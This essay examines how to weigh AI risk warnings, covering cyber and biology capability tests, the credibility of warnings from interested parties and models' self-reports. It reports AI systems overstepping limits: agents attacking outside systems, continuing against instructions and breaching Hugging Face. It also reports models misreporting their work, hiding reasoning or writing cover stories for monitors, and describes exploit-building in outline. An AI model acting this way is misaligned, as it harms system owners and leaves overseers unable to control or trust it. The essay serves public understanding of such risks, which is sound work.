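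OpenAI restricted Astra's development while it was unsure whether the model was dangerous. By the time it was sure that Astra was dangerous, the safeguards had changed, and OpenAI prepared to release the model because it concluded that they reduced the risk enough. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To guard against the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse, OpenAI added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions, and planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

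### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

When a model can attack software by itself, a test comes close to showing what would happen in a real attack. In biology, a person still has to carry out the instructions by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much difference this manual step makes.

Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from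 its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

On the study's main measure, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

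The AI group did somewhat better in four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in keeping human cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though this too fell just short of statistical significance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI, though an increase is more probable.

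The interval is wide because so few people finished. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that about 19% would complete the central tasks without AI and 40% with it. Experts and practised forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. All these figures were far too high, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The tasks were too hard to show how much the models helped. ExploitBench had the opposite problem, since it was too easy to show how good Astra was.

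Both sides of the argument about biological risk can therefore cite the trial. People who think the danger is exaggerated can point out that the models had outscored experts on written biology tests, yet did not help novices finish the work. The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment. Real attackers would also face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory.

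Those who are worried can reply that the AI group got further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step, and the group succeeded with the cell cultures about six days sooner. Many participants may also have used the models badly, since they had only four hours of training and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. However, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so practice alone might not have helped much. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

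How much a 1.4-fold increase matters depends on how many people attempt an attack and how much damage one success could do. Suppose 1,000 people tried and 1 in 1,000 would succeed without the models' help. The models would add 0.4 successes on average. That would mean four more deaths on average if each success killed ten people, but it would be a catastrophe if each started a pandemic.

The participants could use Claude Opus 4, the model that Anthropic had put under stricter safeguards a month before the trial began. In Anthropic's own trials, where experts graded the plans that novices wrote, the model had helped significantly. The laboratory trial tested whether participants could do the practical work, such as keeping a culture alive. Its result gives some reason to think that Anthropic's trials overstated the danger. But the laboratory trial could easily have missed a doubling of the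 odds of success, so it can't rule out the kind of help that Anthropic feared or show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

The result also applies only to models available in mid-2025. Participants gained access to GPT-5 partway through the trial and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, developers had released several stronger models, and specialised biology systems were beginning to make fewer of the errors that had held participants back. As of late 2026, there seems to be no comparable laboratory trial with that year's models. A developer deciding about a new model therefore has to choose between relying on the strong evidence from older models and using weaker evidence about the new one.

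### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers push it as hard as they can, but not how inclined it is to do it unprompted. One model may be able to break into a server but never do so unless someone asks, while a less skilled model may try whenever a task becomes difficult. To measure that tendency, testers have to put the model in an ordinary situation, leave it alone and count how often it misbehaves. One bad action proves that the tendency exists, but its frequency depends heavily on the situation.

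After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test from similar tasks that gave models an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its own programming work, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol. It called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to act as people intend.

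The UK AI Security Institute's simulations gave a more worrying result. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs Astra carried on even after being explicitly told that such targets were off limits.

Both results could be right. The two sets of tests ran without the usual protections, so the difference probably comes from the situations tested. OpenAI had modelled its test on an incident it already knew about, and had trained Astra to respect security restrictions. The institute tried a different kind of opportunity. It also noted that Astra may have detected the simulation. If so, the result could be off in either direction, because a model might behave better when it detects a test, or worse because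 it treats the targets as unreal.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, more because of how the model tended to behave than because of what it could do. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive, in that it did not always accurately describe what it had done.

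*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing "a trade-off". OpenAI had been trying to stop its models from giving up before finishing a task. A model that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles are there for a reason. If a user asks for a report and a password blocks one of the files, a persistent model may look for a way round the password when it should ask. It is worse if the model then describes its work inaccurately, because the user may never learn what it did.

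OpenAI based the decision on its internal tests. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the original Wall Street Journal report did not name the evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the problems in GPT-6.1 Astra, reuse its base model for later versions of GPT-6 and reward the correct behaviour in further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. By then it had cut off its most capable systems' internet access and resumed training them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

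The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, according to the passages of OpenAI's system card that thezvi quotes. That resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model's fault may be much milder, but without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders can't tell how much of the problem OpenAI fixed and how much it decided to accept.

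## How much should a warning count when the person giving it has an interest?

Outsiders know about the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra mainly because OpenAI described them, and OpenAI has a financial interest in what people believe about its models. Many others who speak publicly about AI risk also have something to gain or lose. An interest may lead someone to give a warning whether or not the danger is real, though it doesn't make the warning false.

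Suppose a firm warns about 90% of its dangerous models and 60% of its safe ones, perhaps because warnings bring publicity. If 100 of its 1,000 models are dangerous, it warns about 90 dangerous models and 540 safe ones. A listener who put the chance of danger at 10% before hearing a warning should then raise it to about 14% (90 out of 630). If the warning came from an independent tester who warns about 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, the listener should raise it to about 47%. Both figures come from Bayes' rule, as in the pathogen example.

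The firm's silence would be more informative than its warning. The firm gives no warning about 10 of the dangerous models and 360 of the safe ones, so its silence lowers the chance that a model is dangerous to 2.7%.

These rates are invented. Nobody has measured the actual rates for any company, so listeners have to estimate them from what the speaker stands to gain and how earlier warnings turned out.

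### GPT-2: needless alarm or cheap rehearsal?

OpenAI gave one of the earliest such warnings about a language model on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it would not release the trained model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure and published a much smaller version with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI staged the release to allow time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

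Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described academics' reaction as largely negative. Some said GPT-2 was nothing special, or that OpenAI was withholding it only to get media attention. EFF, a digital-rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Others supported the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that faking media had never been so easy, at a time when people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

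OpenAI and its partners used the delay to collect evidence. In a Cornell University test, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on extremist texts and showed that it could then produce propaganda for four ideologies. This demonstrated a capability for harm, but OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

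One reading is that the alarm was needless. The restriction could not have prevented much harm, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger models before November. The other reading is that GPT-2 was low-stakes practice for handling more dangerous models. OpenAI kept to its release schedule even after larger models had appeared because it wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

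These readings are compatible. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 seems to have been inaccurate, but the nine-month delay probably did the public little harm, because people could use the smaller versions and few depended on the large one. But the finding on misuse is weaker than it looks. OpenAI published it the day it released the full model, so it could only describe what people had done with the smaller versions or with copies others had built. The rehearsal also did not guarantee that later staged releases would work. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* records that in 2022 the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer began offering access through its own servers.

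### Is danger good advertising?

Since then, critics have continued to accuse AI companies of seeking publicity. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies seeking enormous investments need to sell an enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could cause human extinction. He says an alarmist warning can also work as an advertisement, whether or not the speaker intends it to, but he does not deny that the risks may be real.

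Critics also accuse developers of wanting rules that keep out competitors. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan reposted as *AI leaders beg* (2026). He wrote that large companies could absorb the fixed costs but businesses making small custom models could not.

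Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls the idea that AI safety is a corporate plot "clearly false". He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

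This is good evidence that many people who give warnings believe them, but sincere people can also raise false alarms. The survey is about AI in general, so it may affect a listener's starting probability, but it isn't evidence about any particular model. Sacks's objection doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. If the rules would drive out small companies, that is a drawback even if everyone who supports the rules is honest.

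### Does withholding a model prove that a company means it?

A developer that withholds a model loses revenue, so its warning is usually more credible than one that costs nothing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. But thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says the company sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

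Amodei's latest example, reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), was that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. No security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

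Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the claimed delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, points out that outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The article accepts that some delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay.

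The delay may not have cost Anthropic much either. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A major index added the shares that day and index funds had to buy them, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise. But if investors reward announcements of caution, a company has a reason to make them even when it sees no particular danger.

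### Critics have interests too

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, so he has a commercial reason to play down warnings that could slow the industry. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that he called the fears a distraction, though he also said "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Doubt about a product's dangers can protect its sales, as it did for tobacco.

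The same arithmetic applies to denials. Suppose a chip seller would deny the danger 95% of the time if a model were safe and 90% of the time if it were dangerous. His denial should lower a listener's estimate of the chance of danger only from 10% to 9.5%. If he admitted the danger instead, the estimate should rise to 18%, because he would be twice as likely to admit it about a dangerous model as about a safe one. People can therefore learn more from a speaker who goes against his own interest.

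Warnings from rival developers are harder to interpret, because criticising a competitor's approach to safety can be good for business. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta have criticised Anthropic as too willing to let AI systems make decisions that should stay with people. Anthropic's Amodei called the charge "absurd" and described some of his rivals' messaging as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", according to Business Standard. All three men help run companies that compete for the same customers. It is easier to judge their argument by looking at what each company lets its products do without human approval.

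### What employees told Axios

Employees see models and test results that outsiders don't. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

The sources said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Researchers also said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future models for internal use and selling only products built with them. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before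 safety.

Mills did not name her sources, and some of those she described were outside the two companies. Her article does not identify the tests in which control failed or publish their results, so readers can't judge how serious the failures were. Two dozen people also can't show how common a view is among all the staff.

OpenAI and Anthropic both replied without disputing the main claim. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the article included no executive response to the charge about profit.

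Six days later, Amodei confirmed part of the story when he wrote that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed training. His statement is evidence that the company was worried enough to slow down, but it does not confirm that models had become uncontrollable in tests. The breach of Hugging Face by unreleased OpenAI models is better evidence of that loss of control.

Employees who own shares may lose money by raising an alarm, which makes their warning more credible. Anonymity protects them from retaliation, but it protects their reputations too if they are wrong. They may also share a culture. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, so some of them probably worried about AI before they saw an internal model.

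How much a shared culture matters depends on whether the employees formed their views separately. Suppose each would be twice as likely to warn about a dangerous model as about a safe one. Five independent warnings would raise the probability of danger from 10% to 78%. If four of the employees were repeating what the fifth had told them, the probability would rise only to 18%. Mills's readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Her article is therefore a strong reason to let outsiders examine the test results, but a much weaker reason to withhold any particular model permanently.

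### Access, precision and checking

Access doesn't help the public much if the person who has it can't share what they saw. In November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that, judged by scores on well-specified tests, Anthropic was developing AI roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly with the help of AI. But Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research.

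That may be a legitimate reason, but readers still have to trust METR, which depends on Anthropic's permission to do such work. Readers have more reason to trust METR than an unnamed source, because the researchers put their names to a specific conclusion and could lose their reputations over it. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Claims about particular software flaws, like those Anthropic made about Claude Mythos, give outsiders more to check.

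A precise warning makes it easier to hold the speaker accountable later. In the autumn of 2026, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The time limit helps, but "a reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 50%, so six months without a disaster would not show that he had been wrong. If he had given a percentage, people could at least compare it with his other forecasts.

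### Whose forecasts have been right?

Forecasters who give percentages build up a track record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 questions whose answers had become known, taken from the 2022 tournament in which forecasters also estimated the chance of extinction from AI. The participants had underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting other events). Language models scored much higher than expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

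The superforecasters had also estimated a much lower risk of extinction than the AI experts had. Their mistake about progress is a reason to be less confident in that estimate, but it doesn't prove the estimate too low, because a model can do well on a mathematics test without being likely to kill anyone.

Company leaders still expect much faster change than most other forecasters do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. By spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The shift brought them closer to the leaders' position in less than a year, but it doesn't by itself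 show who will be right about superintelligence.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate, too. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group's combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue, but too high on how much the public would care about AI. In the laboratory trial with novices, experts expected far more participants to finish than actually did. A government therefore can't correct expert opinion simply by assuming the danger is always greater than experts think. It needs to know which kinds of questions a forecaster has been right about before.

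### What AI systems say about themselves

An AI system can also give a warning or a reassurance. The company with the pathogen model could ask it whether it would help an attacker and whether it could. Recent studies have compared such answers with what models do.

A model's account of its own behaviour has little value for predicting what it will do. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' descriptions of their own behaviour predicted that behaviour weakly, scoring 0.24 on the study's measure. Other models' answers about themselves were better predictors, scoring 0.35. A model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own. The study's explanation is that models have a general theory of how AI systems behave and repeat it when asked about themselves.

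When the researchers asked about harmful behaviour, models also gave flattering answers, reporting less of it for themselves than for AI agents in general. If the pathogen model said it would never help an attacker, the company would mostly learn what AI systems tend to say about themselves.

Personality questionnaires give a similar result. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that every model rejected a description of itself as deferential. It also compared nine of the models' self-descriptions with ratings by people, and the two were unrelated or inversely related on every trait except wordiness. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) checked how much models agreed with statements about their preferences against how they responded to described situations. For several traits, models that claimed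 more of the trait generally showed less of it.

Models are somewhat better at judging their abilities. Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, and several became more so as they worked through a task with many steps. Most still predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete. After failing, only some models lowered their expectations and made better decisions. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found that AI agents systematically overestimated their chances of completing tasks.

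A model that claims it could design a dangerous pathogen may be wrong about its own ability, but the claim is worth testing. If the model ranks 20 laboratory tasks by how likely it is to succeed, the ranking may help the testers decide where to start. They should still test the tasks at the bottom of the list, because a model hiding an ability would put the most dangerous tasks there.

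## What happened after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at attacking software that the company did not plan to release it to the public. Anthropic's warning about the model, which some critics dismissed as marketing, concerned specific flaws that outsiders could eventually examine. Nearly eight months of evidence has become available since then.

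### What Anthropic claimed and published

An attacker who wants to break in through a program needs a flaw, or vulnerability, and then an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program should not allow. Finding a flaw is a different skill from writing an exploit for it. The most dangerous flaws are often zero-days, which the program's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.

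According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at both tasks, and had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company described three examples that the software's makers had already fixed. The first was a flaw that had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The second had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a program that encodes and decodes video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The third was a group of flaws in Linux that the model had combined to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

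Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon and wanted defenders to have Mythos Preview first. It gave restricted access to the model through Project Glasswing to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and promised a public report within 90 days.

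Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the technical evidence the same day, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Their method was simple. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, had the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain flaws, and asked it to find one. A second copy of the model then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. On OpenBSD, about a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

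The OpenBSD flaw was subtle. When data sent over a connection goes missing, OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked the end of each range of data that the other computer reported receiving, but not the start. An attacker could send a start number so far out of range that the arithmetic wrapped round, like a car's mileage counter rolling over. The number then passed two comparisons that no normal number could pass together, and the machine crashed when adding to the list it had just emptied.

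The results for exploits were more striking. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. On a set of roughly a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully updated programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some flaws, Anthropic instead published a hash, a short code that is calculated from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. Once the company publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the document existed in April. Until then, the hash does not show that the flaw is real.

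Anthropic also hired experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the experts agreed as often on the rest, the model would have found over a thousand more critical flaws. But the company sent the experts the flaws that looked most serious, so they may agree less often on the rest.

### A simulated attack on a company

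The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a copy of a corporate network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

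In May, AISI tested a newer version, the one Anthropic had given to its partners. It took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also completed a second simulated attack, which no earlier model had done, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 successes on the first network could be due to chance, but the success on the second suggests that the newer version was stronger.

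The simulation made the attacker's job easier because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside. But AISI also limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and the results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money might do better.

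The July breach of Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's models rather than Mythos Preview, showed that the danger extends beyond simulations. The OpenAI models chained together at least three previously unknown flaws, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

### Could cheaper models do the same?

AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix software flaws, had a different objection. Its researcher Stanislav Fort isolated the relevant code for the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, most of which anyone could download. He reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models recognised a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. One of the models cost 11 cents per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

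The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One of the eight models worked out the whole problem and another came close, while a third labelled the code safe. After a reader's question, Fort also gave six of the models the corrected FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one was right every time, and three reported a flaw every time. A model that labelled all code dangerous would also have passed the original FreeBSD test.

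Fort had also told the models where to look. A large program may contain hundreds of thousands of files, so a flaw is much easier to find when the search starts in the right place. He acknowledges that his tests do not show that small models can find and exploit such flaws by themselves. He argues that a well-designed system can use cheap models to narrow the search and then filter out their mistakes.

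AISLE's earlier work supports him better than the test does. By April it had used models from several developers to find more than 180 flaws, confirmed by outsiders, in over 30 projects. That is good evidence that AI could find serious flaws before Mythos. But AISLE has a commercial reason to say that the surrounding system matters more than the model.

To build an attack on the FreeBSD flaw, Mythos Preview had to work within a limit of about 304 bytes at a time. The full attack needed more than 1,000, so the model split it over 15 requests. When Fort described the same obstacle to the small models, none suggested splitting the attack this way. Several suggested other approaches, but he did not test them.

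Later tests confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at this step. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) used ExploitBench, on which GPT-6 Astra later got a perfect score. Its 41 flaws are all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Mythos Preview ran its own code through 21 of them. The only other model to succeed did so with 2, and needed special software. Anthropic ran the tests of its own models, but the university researchers who built ExploitBench checked the results.

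### Epoch AI's verdict and the release of GPT-5.5

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them on building exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

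Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. Companies in Project Glasswing disclosed many more flaws after they received the model, but they also received up to $100 million worth of free use. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

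OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests, and no immediate catastrophe followed, so sceptics asked what Anthropic had been afraid of. Epoch AI found that the scores were similar because some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview and because both models scored close to the maximum on several tests. Mythos Preview was much better on harder tests of building exploits.

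The calm after GPT-5.5's release is therefore evidence against the claim that any model close to Mythos Preview would cause a disaster within weeks. It is weaker evidence about a model that can reliably turn flaws into working attacks, or about what attackers might do with several months to learn. It also suggests that by late April, the main added risk of releasing Mythos Preview was its greater skill at building exploits, since people could already find many flaws with other models.

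### Many more flaws made public

Software makers and security researchers publish known flaws in a shared catalogue, where each flaw gets a number and usually a severity rating. Epoch AI counted the high and critical flaws published by 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Linux. The count for June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the monthly peak before the Mythos announcement. Later corrections to the catalogue raised that earlier peak from about 440 to 490, so June's total of about 1,550 is now a little over three times as high. July's total was about 2,500, or five times the earlier peak.

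The whole catalogue, which covers many more organisations, kept growing into the autumn. These figures come from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026):

| Month | High and critical flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,718 | 4,235 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 | 5,923 |
| June 2026 | 4,125 | 7,815 |
| August 2026 | 7,045 | 12,252 |
| October 2026 | 8,491 | 17,004 |

FIRST, an association of computer security teams, had predicted the number of new flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that by the middle of the year the count was running more than 46% above that forecast, on course for roughly 66,000. By 20 November it had passed 100,000.

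It isn't clear how much of the rise is due to Mythos Preview. The number was already climbing in March, though Anthropic was using the model by then. OpenAI started a similar programme for defenders in May, more people went looking for flaws, and FIRST's forecasters also point to changes in how organisations report them. Publishing a flaw helps only if the maker fixes it and users install the fix before an attacker exploits it.

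The announcement itself changed how companies behaved. Alspach (2026), in *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, quotes a security consultant who says company boards are now listening, though progress varies widely. Anthropic might have achieved some of this by issuing the warning and releasing the model anyway, so the change supports the warning more than the restriction.

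### Few flaws marked as fixed

Patrick Garrity is a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws. He has followed Anthropic's claims since April. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that Project Glasswing has found. The table compares VulnCheck's September count with its November count, which Infosecurity Magazine reported.

| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
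| Findings Anthropic claimed | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Duplicates and withdrawn findings | 247 | 2,073 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

The 217 fixed flaws are about 0.6% of everything Anthropic claimed to have found, or 4% of the ledger's entries, excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings. Only 15 fixes had appeared since September. Garrity concluded that the evidence "still doesn't match the launch narrative".

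The ledger probably misses some fixes. Garrity noted in June, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, that it listed 27 fixed flaws when Anthropic had mentioned 88 published advisories, and that it left out the FreeBSD flaw from the launch. It may also omit flaws that partners found and fixed in their own products. The figure of 217 is therefore better read as the number of fixes the public can trace than as the total.

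Human labor limits how quickly flaws can be fixed. In October, Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. At its average pace since April, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two more years. After a review, a maintainer, often a volunteer, still has to write and test the fix.

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The first scan with Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and Stenberg saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. By November, Anthropic had sent him 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 did not describe security flaws and six described minor ones.

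Anthropic claims 94.2% of its findings are real. Stenberg's experience doesn't refute that figure, because people had already checked curl with several AI tools, so few real flaws may have been left. Still, he had to read all the reports. In April, Carlini and colleagues said that human checking would keep Anthropic from flooding maintainers with work. By October, the company had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk.

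### What attackers did

In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first attacker Google had caught with a zero-day exploit that it believed was made with AI. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thought it might have prevented the attack by finding the exploit first.

The threat was still hard to see in the overall figures for the first half of the year. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that far more flaws were becoming public, but that the number attackers exploited was not growing from year to year.

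Google published more worrying findings on 17 November. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, attackers had exploited an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026, up from 8 in 2025. They exploited 22 in August, but a single month doesn't establish a trend. VulnCheck's earlier finding may still be right, since it covers only the months to June and includes flaws that makers already knew about.

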